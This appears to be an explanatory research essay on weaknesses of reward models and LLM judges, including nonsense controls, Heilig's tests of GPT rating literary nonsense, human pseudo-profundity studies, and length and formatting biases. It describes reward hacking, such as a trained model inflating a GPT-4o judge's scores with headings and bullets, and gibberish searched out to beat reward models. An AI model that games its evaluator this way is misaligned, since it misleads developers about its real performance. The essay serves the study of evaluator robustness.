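The results do not fit the strong form of the fluency explanation. Changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution unchanged, so a model that scored only the solution's fluency would give the same score, but Qwen's score fell by 0.85. The style tests do not help decide between the explanations, because a rephrased solution is about as fluent as the original and both explanations predict little change.

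*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that reward models have different weaknesses. It tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions, using three changes that should not affect correctness: adding redundant steps, reordering steps where the logic allowed it, and adding confident phrases such as "clearly". Math-Shepherd and Skywork were especially sensitive to the order of the steps, while the Qwen and DeepSeek models were more sensitive to redundant steps. Adding redundant steps raised Qwen's score by more than 10% on 47.6% of the solutions.

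That seems to contradict Qwen's indifference to wordiness in the other study, but Tiwari and colleagues lengthened existing steps instead of adding new ones. The way a researcher combines the step scores matters too. Shihab and colleagues show that if the total is an average of k steps, adding m more changes it by:

change = m / (k + m) × (average score of the new steps − average score of the old steps)

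If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding four restatements that average 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the score to 0.75. If the score is instead the lowest step score, as it was for Qwen in Tiwari and colleagues' tests, extra steps cannot raise it unless they change the scores of later steps. A weakness may therefore come partly from how the step scores are combined rather than from the model.

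Xu and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues both found that changing the numbers in a question affected scores more than replacing the whole question. The training data may explain this. Language models often copy numbers wrongly, so training sets probably contain many such errors but few solutions to an entirely different problem. A reward model would then learn to detect wrong numbers but miss a solution to the wrong problem, even though a person would find the second error more obvious.

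The evidence so far favours separate blind spots, but fluency could still contribute to the scores. To measure its contribution, a researcher could compare a clumsy but correct solution with grammatical nonsense in mathematical language, both shown with the right question, but none of these studies did.

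## Literary-sounding nonsense and the comparison with human readers, 2025 to 2026

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, used literary nonsense to test OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It is harder to say what score such a text should get than it is for a mathematics reply with no solution, which deserves no marks, because literary quality has no answer key and some admired poems make little literal sense. The main public account of the work is The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 report from the news agency AFP, which described the work as not yet peer-reviewed.

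### A plain scene made steadily stranger

Heilig started with a 14-word scene: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The models rated each text's literary quality out of 10, and Heilig repeated the tests many times.

The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning features on. One of the most extreme versions also got a high rating. It begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

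The AFP report in The Star doesn't give the score of any version, so "higher" could mean a rise from 5 to 6 or from 3 to 9. It also omits the number of runs, but that matters less than the number of scenes, since repeated ratings of one text show only how stable its score is.

The scores for each version would also help identify the fault. If the plain scene scored 4 and both the version with one noir detail and the complete nonsense scored 7, the model would be rewarding a little atmosphere and failing to deduct points when the meaning disappears. If the scores were 4, 7 and 9, it would be rewarding each added bit of ornament, regardless of meaning.

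The extreme version has rarer words, more imagery and looser grammar than the plain one, and it no longer mentions the man, the rain or the camera. Because all of these change at once, a high score could come from vocabulary alone, as it largely did when e-rater marked BABEL essays.

### Could the nonsense deserve its score?

One objection to the experiment is that far-fetched imagery can have literary merit. The plain scene is deliberately flat, and a critic could reasonably give it a low mark. The strange version has images, which a willing reader might take as the end of the world seen through a security camera. On this view, ranking it above the plain scene is a matter of taste.

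Readers do not always require poetry to make sense. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, people rated how much sense modern and nonsense poems made. Among poems by human writers, nonsense averaged 1.71 and modern poetry 1.61, which was not a significant difference, although the researchers had expected nonsense to score lower. Readers did rate the nonsense poems as less serious. An evaluator that marked down every poem with a low score for sense would therefore mark down serious modern poetry along with the nonsense.

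The objection shows that the right score for Heilig's nonsense is unknown, but it does not make every score equally reasonable. If the merit lies in particular images, some combinations of the same words should be better than others. A researcher could test whether a judge responds to the images, without knowing the right score for any single text, by putting random words from Heilig's categories into the same sentence frame, perhaps fifty times. A judge that gives all fifty texts an 8 is rewarding the word list, while one whose scores rise and fall with those of experienced readers is more likely to be responding to the images.

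The models may also be applying a standard that many critics would accept in principle, that good writing takes risks. By that standard, the plain scene can't score very high, and nonsense can look like a risk. Their error would then be failing to distinguish risks that succeed from those that don't.

### When one score combines several qualities

A judge might recognise that a text makes no sense and still give it the higher overall score. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) describes a small pilot in which ChatGPT-5 rated five haiku from 1 to 5 on seven scales, and an overall score combined the seven ratings. The pilot is too small to support conclusions about the model's taste, but its scales illustrate the problem. The scores below are invented, and a scale for literary wording replaces the one for haiku-like wording.

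| Scale | Plain scene | Nonsense version |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 5 | 4 |
| Literary wording | 1 | 5 |
| Poeticness | 1 | 5 |
| Coherence | 5 | 1 |
| Understandability | 5 | 1 |
| Overall appreciation | 2 | 3 |
| Unexpectedness | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 2.9 | 3.4 |

This judge gives the nonsense the lowest possible marks for coherence and understandability, yet the nonsense still wins on average score. Three of the seven scales reward unusual language, and only two reward meaning. Giving more weight to the two scales for meaning would reverse the result.

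A single rating for literary quality can hide the same trade-off. Heilig's test would be much easier to interpret if it asked for a separate coherence rating, because coherence should fall as the scene dissolves. If a model's coherence rating rose along with its quality rating, literary taste would be a poor explanation.

Consistent scores do not show that a literary judge has read the text closely. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, used language models to assess 50 canonical stories, 30 pulp stories and 20 stories written by language models. Scores based on the text were almost the same as scores based on metadata about the story. Wang and Zhou present this as a sign of reliability, but it could also mean that the text added little to what the model inferred from the metadata, especially for famous works. Putting nonsense under the title of a canonical story would help distinguish the two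 explanations.

### Nonsense added to an argument

In another test, which largely avoids the problem of taste, Heilig added nonsense to an argument and asked GPT to evaluate it. According to The Star, the nonsense could influence GPT's response either positively or negatively.

Adding a meaningless sentence to a deductive argument cannot change whether the premises guarantee the conclusion, because the sentence makes no claim. An evaluator that judges only validity should therefore give the same verdict with or without it.

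An evaluator instructed to score clarity too has good reason to mark the altered argument down, but a higher score is much harder to defend. The test is weakest as a control when the instructions ask only whether an argument is "good", because a lower score could reflect either confusion or a fair complaint about the writing.

| Test | What a sound evaluator should do | Could literary merit explain a different result? |
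|---|---|---|
| Rate the literary quality of the plain and nonsense scenes | Unknown | Yes |
| Rate the coherence of both scenes | Score the nonsense lower | Hardly |
| Judge the validity of an argument with nonsense added | Give the same verdict | No |
| Judge the overall quality of that argument | Give the same or a lower score | Hardly |

Averaging can also hide errors in opposite directions. If nonsense raises one argument's score by 2 points and lowers another's by 2, the average change is zero, although the evaluator has made two errors. The average absolute change would be 2. AFP's report gives neither average.

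Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, told AFP that such a weakness could leave processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation". He gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions. A given phrase might raise or lower a paper's score, but an author with access to the same model could test many phrases before submitting and use the one that raised the score most, much as Zheng and colleagues tuned their constant reply.

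Heilig is also concerned that models could pass the bias on, since companies use models to judge other models during development. He did find the effect in several versions of GPT. That is consistent with his explanation, but the versions may also share training data and human raters, and either could produce the same taste without one model teaching it to the next. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one against a judge with the bias and one against a judge without it, and then compare their ratings of new nonsense. (The nonsense would have to be new because Heilig noticed GPT calling some of his published phrases a "literary experiment".)

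### Do impressive words fool people too?

Shevlin, who was not involved in the research, accepted that nonsense could bypass a model's judgement, but he doubted that people are very different. A good deal of evidence supports his view.

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor pose as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an expert on game theory, and give professional educators a lively lecture full of double talk, invented words and contradictions. Most of the 55 people who saw it live or on video responded favourably. The study shows that a charming speaker could get good ratings with very little content, but it had no ordinary lecture for comparison, so we can't tell whether the audience would have preferred him to an expert. Many of the things they praised, such as his manner, were also real.

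Gordon Pennycook and colleagues ran a closer equivalent of Heilig's test in 2015. Their paper, *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, is about statements that sound deep but are too vague to mean much. According to a student research post by Thomas (2026), the statements combined spiritual buzzwords from the author Deepak Chopra's Twitter feed, with help from an online generator of New Age phrases. Participants rated them from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). More than 80% found the statements at least somewhat profound, but participants consistently gave higher ratings to real quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain".

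Pennycook and colleagues proposed two possible reasons for such ratings. Some people may be inclined to accept any statement as meaningful, while others may fail to notice that a particular statement is empty. Both can produce the same average rating, but a lenient person who gives every statement an extra point can still rank real quotations above fakes, while someone who gives both a 3 cannot tell them apart.

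Scientific vocabulary has a similar effect to spiritual vocabulary. Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020), in *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, measured how readily people saw truth in nonsensical scientific statements. Across three studies with 1,948 participants, people more receptive to scientific nonsense also tended to be more receptive to pseudo-profound nonsense, so the technical jargon in Heilig's texts would plausibly impress some human readers too.

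Some readers are more easily impressed by literary-sounding nonsense than others. *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) reports a correlation of −0.28 between IQ and profundity ratings among 672 people. IQ therefore accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ratings, so plenty of intelligent people must have been impressed. *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025) describes a meta-analysis that found the same tendency, along with links to faith in intuition and belief in the paranormal. A comparison between GPT and "people" therefore has to specify which people, since literary editors would be a more demanding standard than a general online sample.

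### The same statements rated by people and models

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) tested Shevlin's comparison directly, two years before Heilig's experiments. The researchers gave GPT-4 and several other models the kinds of statements Pennycook and colleagues had used, which were mundane statements, pseudo-profound ones and motivational quotations. Both people and models rated motivational quotations the most profound and mundane statements the least. Their ratings of individual statements were also correlated.

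Most of the models gave higher ratings than people did, though one, Tk-instruct, gave lower ratings. The human average for the pseudo-profound statements was 2.56, which the researchers describe as non-profound because it is significantly below 3, the middle of the scale. But the original labels for 2 and 3 were "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound", so people were not really rejecting these statements.

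Much of the difference between people and models looks like leniency, because the models gave higher ratings in general, not only to nonsense. Raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so it would cause extra errors only where a developer sets a fixed pass mark, such as accepting anything that scores at least 3.

Adding examples to the prompt lowered the models' ratings of the pseudo-profound statements until they no longer differed significantly from human ratings. The examples lowered ratings mainly for these statements, so they did more than make the models stricter overall. Asking the models to reason step by step did not have this benefit, which fits Heilig's result with reasoning switched on. Extra reasoning may give a model more chances to invent a meaning for the text.

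The human ranking supports Shevlin more than the averages do. People rated pseudo-profound nonsense above mundane statements, and Heilig's plain scene is the literary counterpart of a mundane statement, so they might well rate his nonsense above his plain scene too. But literary quality differs from profundity, and the AFP report mentions no human ratings of Heilig's texts.

A third text, a well-written version of the same rainy street scene, would make the comparison more informative. It would serve the same purpose as the real quotations in the study by Pennycook and colleagues. If experienced readers ranked the well-written scene above the nonsense and GPT reversed them, GPT would have a fault that those readers did not share. If both ranked the well-written scene first and the plain one last, Heilig's result would look more like an ordinary dislike of flat prose. Raters could also judge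 how much sense each text makes and how easy it is to think of a context in which it would make sense, the two questions that Olsen and Padó asked people and language models about odd sentences. The second question would let raters give suggestive imagery some credit without treating it as clear.

There are some signs that models and ordinary readers differ. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber* describes experiments in which about 2,500 adults rated short stories by human authors or by ChatGPT imitating their style. Nearly all groups of readers preferred ChatGPT's stories, and the researchers suggest this may be because they were clearer and less complex. Readers with that taste would be unlikely to enjoy literary-sounding nonsense, but the explanation is only a suggestion and none of the stories was nonsense.

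Models can also share a human bias but show it more strongly. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that both people and models judged literary texts differently depending on whether a label attributed them to a human or an AI, and that the effect was stronger in the models. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly found that reward models had stronger preferences than people for features such as jargon. Even if Shevlin is right that people and models share the weakness, the models could still be worse judges.

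Even if human readers were as easily impressed by nonsense as a model is, asking several of them would give more protection than asking one model repeatedly. If each reader has an independent 30% chance of being impressed by a nonsense text, a majority of three readers will approve it 22% of the time, and a majority of eleven only 8% of the time. Asking one model eleven times helps much less, because its repeated judgements tend to share the same error. Human readers are not fully independent either, since they share fashions and training, but a journal can choose reviewers with different tastes.

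### Other developers' models

Heilig's tests, as AFP describes them, covered only OpenAI's models. The 2023 study of profundity included other developers' models, but all the models it tested are now old. Thomas analysed how language models internally represent 600 statements, including 200 genuine quotations and 200 pseudo-profound ones, and concluded that the models were picking up patterns of abstract vocabulary instead of depth. This fits the idea that Heilig's word lists raised the scores, but Thomas's work was a student project, and how a model groups sentences internally does not determine the scores it gives them.

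Models from different developers perform very differently on BullshitBench, a benchmark of nonsensical prompts. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models generally accepted such prompts at least half the time. Anthropic's later models challenged them more than 90% of the time, while GPT and Gemini models remained less likely to object.

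That does not show that Claude would give Heilig's nonsense a low score. BullshitBench measures whether a model flags a nonsensical request, but a request to rate literary quality is sensible and implies that the text is literature. A model could flag "eschaton pooling" in a technical question and still rate it highly in a poem. Testing each developer's models on the same phrases in both settings would show how much the instruction to judge literature changes their responses.

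## What a failed or a passed control proves

If people agree that a text is meaningless and the task has a right answer (aesthetic tasks may not), an evaluator that ranks the text above a real answer has made a mistake. The high score alone does not show that fluency caused the mistake, because there are several possible causes and each must be tested with its own comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it | Result that points to it |
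|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The nonsense and its shuffled twin | Only the grammatical version scores well |
| Shared keywords | The nonsense with and without the prompt's topic words | The score falls when the topic words go |
| Length | The same kind of nonsense at several lengths | The score follows the length |
| Layout | The nonsense as plain text and with headings and bullets | The score rises with the formatting |
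| Unfamiliar input | Several unrelated kinds of gibberish | They all score well |
| Parsing fault | The judge's raw reply and the recorded score | The two disagree, or the judge misread where the text ended |

A control can fail for more than one reason at once, so a researcher should change one property at a time. The right fix depends on the cause. For instance, GPT-4's errors on random words depended on the inserted query, so training it to prefer grammatical text would probably not have helped.

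Length can raise or lower a score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). An older model, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the two answers were about equally long, but it usually chose the correct answer when that was the long one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. A 500-word piece of nonsense would therefore have an advantage with the older model and a disadvantage with those newer ones, regardless of its content.

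Another way to isolate a cause is to change the evaluator instead of the text. Before a reward model computes a score, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these numbers over wordy answers and over concise ones, and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as the direction p that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from every text before scoring it:

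h′ = h − (p · h) p

If a nonsense text lost much of its score after this step, wordiness would have been part of the reason it scored well. Fein and colleagues tested the step on ordinary answers, not on nonsense, and it reduced the length bias without lowering accuracy. It also worked for biases involving hedging and the order of the answers. It worked poorly for flattery and for a reward model's bias toward the style of a particular language model, which a single direction does not capture.

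A parsing fault differs from other failures because the evaluator may not have judged the text as intended. An LLM judge receives a template with slots for the question and the answers, and an answer that imitates the template can make the judge misread where one slot ends and the next begins. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, describe the engineered constant reply of Zheng and colleagues as structured gibberish that disrupts the template. The reply's high win rate is therefore weak evidence of what the judge rewards in an answer.

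### Why grammar and meaning overlap

The shuffled twin separates grammar from vocabulary, but no set of texts completely separates grammar from meaning. An ideal experiment would have four texts, one for each combination of grammatical or ungrammatical with meaningful or meaningless, but no text is both fully meaningful and thoroughly ungrammatical.

Shuffling the words of the strong answer removes much of its meaning along with its grammar, because English relies on word order to express who does what. "The Moon circles the Earth" and "The Earth circles the Moon" contain the same words, and a reader who sees those words in random order cannot tell which sentence the writer intended. Shuffling therefore doesn't produce an answer that loses its fluency but keeps its content.

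In the earlier worked example, shuffling the nonsense lowered its reward by 3.0 points. Suppose shuffling the strong answer lowered its reward by 4.5 points. The extra 1.5 points could be the reward for content that the shuffling destroyed, or the reward model might give more credit for grammar when a text makes sense. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

A low score is also hard to interpret when the control replaces words. "The Moon persuades sunlight" has its subject, verb and object in the right order, but "persuade" normally takes an object that can change its mind. Linguists disagree about whether breaking such a restriction is an error of grammar or of meaning, so a low score for the sentence could reflect either.

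Milder damage gets closer to the missing text. "The Moon reflect sunlight. As it circle the Earth, we sees more or less of its bright half" is ungrammatical but clear. A researcher can damage the verbs of the nonsense in the same way, then compare the score gap between the intact answer and the intact nonsense with the gap between their damaged versions. If the gaps are similar, small grammatical errors have little effect on how much the model rewards content. This is little evidence about badly scrambled sentences, which would lose their meaning.

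Wu and colleagues use the same principle in reWordBench. They point out that putting an answer in quotation marks leaves its meaning unchanged but arguably worsens its style, so a slightly lower score would be fair. They therefore make the same change to both the good and the bad answer, and check whether the evaluator still ranks them in the same order.

### Random tokens and plausible errors

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure because nonsense is easier to reject than a plausible error. Zhang and colleagues recently ran a nonsense control on two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one of which, built on Llama 3.1 8B, was ranked first on RewardBench 2. For each of 100 prompts, they made eight texts of 2,048 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and compared each text's reward with that of an answer written by GPT-5.

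| Reward model | Mean reward, random tokens | Mean reward, GPT-5 answers | Random texts above their GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama version | −3.42 | +17.48 | 0% |
| Skywork, Qwen version | −7.94 | +8.12 | 1.0% |

The Llama version scored every random text below its reference. All eight texts for a prompt share one reference answer, so the cautious sample size is 100 prompts, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on the true win rate. The average random text scored 20.9 points below the average GPT-5 answer, which the Bradley-Terry formula would convert to about one chance in a billion of winning, but 100 prompts are too few to support a claim that strong.

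The 1% for the Qwen version is eight texts out of 800. The eight random texts for each prompt usually had similar scores, with an average range of about two points, while the GPT-5 reference answers scored about 16 points higher on average. The eight wins therefore probably came from prompts where the GPT-5 answer scored unusually low, and they could all have come from one prompt.

The random-token control rules out the simplest version of the unfamiliar-input explanation, that a reward model gives high scores to anything unlike its training data. It does not test for a preference for fluency, because random tokens have no grammar. They also have no deliberate connection with the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues compared them only with strong answers. Length may also have contributed to the low scores, since Fein and colleagues found a length bias in all five of their reward models, including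 both models tested in this control.

Zhang and colleagues searched against the same Llama-based reward model and found gibberish that outscored the GPT-5 references almost every time. The random texts show fairly well how the model scores arbitrary gibberish, but they are much less useful for predicting how it scores the worst text that someone could find. A developer who trains another model against the reward needs to know both.

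The same reward models also have trouble with errors that look like ordinary answers. Fein and colleagues put an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure", before correct and incorrect answers. A sound reward model should score the four versions in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

An evaluator should rank a confident wrong answer last, because the confidence makes it more misleading. All five reward models tended to prefer the confident wrong answer to the hedged wrong answer. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. Random tokens could not have revealed this fault, because rejecting them takes no knowledge of which answer is correct.

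### The arithmetic of selection

Even a low error rate can be too high when an evaluator scores many answers and the developer keeps only the best. If the evaluator makes an error with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one error in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An error rate of 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 tries, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Wu and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and the chance over that many tries would be 47%. An error rate of 0.1% lowers these chances to about 10% and 6%.

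Keeping the chance of at least one null win in 64 tries below 5% requires an error rate below about 0.08% per comparison. By the 3/n rule, establishing that takes about 3,700 independent comparisons without a null win. Few null tests in the literature come near this number once repeated comparisons on the same prompt count as one.

An error here means that a bad answer outscores all the good ones, which is harder than outscoring a single real answer. A competent model also rarely writes nonsense. If one answer in ten is empty and the evaluator badly overrates 1% of empty answers, only 0.1% of all answers are both empty and badly overrated.

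Answers sampled from the same prompt are not fully independent chances for the evaluator to make an error, because they share that prompt. In the extreme case, an evaluator might fail on every answer to 1% of prompts and on no answers to the rest. The chance of an error on a randomly chosen prompt would then be 1%, however many answers the developer sampled.

Training makes a small error rate more serious. The failed run that Zhao and colleagues reported used 30,000 questions, so with one reply to each, an error rate of 0.01% would produce about three errors in a single pass. Each error rewards the model for a bad reply and makes similar replies more likely, so the error rate rises.

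### Leakage

A published control can stop working if its texts end up in the training data of later models. A developer might add them on purpose or collect them from the web by accident. An evaluator could then learn to reject those particular texts while still accepting new ones of the same kind.

Heilig published details of an early version of his experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", according to *‘Ripe for exploitation’* (2026), an AFP report carried by Malay Mail. This suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise the phrases.

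Heilig's article might also have been in GPT's training data or in the results of a web search. Or GPT might have used the label "literary experiment" simply because it is a natural description of a sentence about an eschaton pooling beneath a fluorescent hum. Heilig could test this with new phrases built from the same word lists. If GPT used the label equally often for the new phrases, the label would be an ordinary description. If GPT used it mainly for the published ones, leakage would be the better explanation, though the test would not show whether the leakage was deliberate.

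If OpenAI did intervene, it apparently did not remove the underlying fault, since Heilig's tests up to GPT-5.4 still found high ratings for nonsense.

Leakage can also make a repair look more effective than it is. Zhao and colleagues kept the test replies out of the null training examples they used to repair their judge. Otherwise, the repaired judge's low error rate could have come from memorising the test.

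The best protection against leakage is to write new nonsense for every evaluation and keep some of it private. Publishing the generator instead of the texts helps other researchers repeat the test, but developers can train on the generator's output too, much as ETS did with BABEL essays. A researcher can measure the effect of leakage by testing the evaluator on both published and new nonsense. A null win rate of 1% on the published texts and 12% on new ones would be strong evidence of leakage, if both sets were equally difficult when first written.

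### Keeping the content and changing the form

Nonsense controls remove an answer's content but keep its form. A model that rejected all nonsense could still judge a good answer differently after someone reworded it. The complementary test catches this by changing the form and keeping the content, which should leave a sound evaluator's verdict unchanged. Both tests are needed, because a reward model that gave every text the same score would pass the second test but would not rank nonsense last.

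Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 such changes to the prompts and answers of RewardBench. Some are paraphrases or typing errors. Others add distractions that a careful reader would ignore. One adds the comment "# bad" to the end of every line of a correct program and "# good" to the end of every line of an incorrect one, which does not change what the programs do.

All ten leading reward models tested became less accurate when the test items were changed. Some of the more adversarial changes pushed accuracy below 50%, the level expected from guessing. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one most accurate on the original items lost first place on 18 of the 28 changes.

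The researchers then trained their own reward model to give a paraphrase the same score as the original. They added a second term to the usual loss, where y is an answer, ỹ is its paraphrase and s is the human score:

loss = (reward(y) − s)² + α (reward(y) − reward(ỹ))²

The first term keeps the reward close to the human score, and the second penalises any difference between the answer and its paraphrase. A larger α gives more weight to stability. The table shows how often the reward model ranked the better answer first, averaged over the changes.

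| Type of item | Standard training, original text | Standard training, changed text | With paraphrase term, original text | With paraphrase term, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat with subtle differences | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The new term made the model less accurate on the original text and, except on safety, more accurate on the changed text. On safety items, the drop in accuracy from original to changed text shrank only because accuracy on the original text was lower. The training used only paraphrases but also helped with other kinds of change, so the model did not merely learn to recognise the changes in its training data. When the researchers used the new reward model to select answers or train on them, an LLM judge preferred the results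 to those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of cases.

Paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy on chat items by 5.0 percentage points, while the other changes lowered it by an average of 15.9. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small sample for changes in meaning, so the 5.0-point drop may include a few cases where the reward model was right to change its ranking.

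### The same answers reformatted

Jinyan Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, used a reformatting test to investigate a suspicious training run. Su was training four models with different mixtures of rewards, and GPT-4o supplied some of the rewards by comparing answers with a reference. In one run, the small model Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. After about 400 steps, its scores suddenly rose on both HotpotQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had not trained on.

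At the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of the model's answers to 150 SimpleQA questions correct, up from 5.3% before training. Only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". Regrading the same answers five times gave scores between 32.0% and 34.0%, so the judge was making much the same mistakes each time.

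Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to the answers without changing their content, and had the GPT-4o judge mark them again. In a second test, a newer OpenAI model did the reformatting. The table shows the share of answers marked correct.

| Model and questions | As written | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
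| After training, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Before training, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| After training, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the untrained model's score in all four comparisons, by 7 to 15 points. Su concludes that GPT-4o gives structured answers higher scores, and that the trained model gained nothing from reformatting because it already used the style that the judge scored highest. Three of the trained model's four results fit that explanation, but its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o did the reformatting.

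The conclusion also assumes that the reformatting did not change the content, and Su reports no check of this. A capable model may correct a wrong answer while rewriting it, even if it isn't asked to. The newer model produced larger gains for the untrained answers than GPT-4o did, which could be because it corrected more of them or because it was better at formatting. Searching the reformatted answers for the reference answer, as Su did with the originals, would help settle the question.

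A nonsense control might well have missed the problem, because the trained model's answers were wrong but perfectly readable. The judge's fault showed up only when a model was rewarded for exploiting it, and then in only one of the 12 runs that used the judge's factual-question reward. Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and has not seen the problem since, but does not say how many runs that covers. If one run in 12 normally went wrong, 12 more runs would all look normal 35% of the time even if the new prompt made no difference. It would take about 35 normal runs to be reasonably confident that the change had helped.

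### Do gains after training clear an evaluator?

Improvement in the model being trained does not prove that a reward model is sound, so a developer can't use it to dismiss a poor score on nonsense. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with true rewards.

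Random rewards work like a null control for the whole training process, since they contain no information and should teach the model nothing about mathematics. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and compares each one's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When the rewards are random, every answer has an expected advantage of zero, so these changes should roughly cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement under random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far an update can change the model's probabilities. They show that the rule can strengthen habits the model already has, even when the rewards are uninformative.

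One such habit in this model was writing code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers that did so rose from 65% to more than 90% under these uninformative rewards. Random rewards often did not improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which may not have had a useful habit to strengthen.

If a new reward model raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 20 points, random rewards would have raised it slightly more. A fairer test is to train a second copy with random rewards and credit the reward model only with the difference. By that standard, perfect rewards added only 7.7 points for this model. Repeating the comparison on other model families would show whether the difference depends on behavior particular to Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

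The final test also needs a grader other than the evaluator being tested. SimpleQA was new to Su's model, but GPT-4o graded the model's answers both in training and on SimpleQA, so the evaluator's fault appeared in the results as an improvement.
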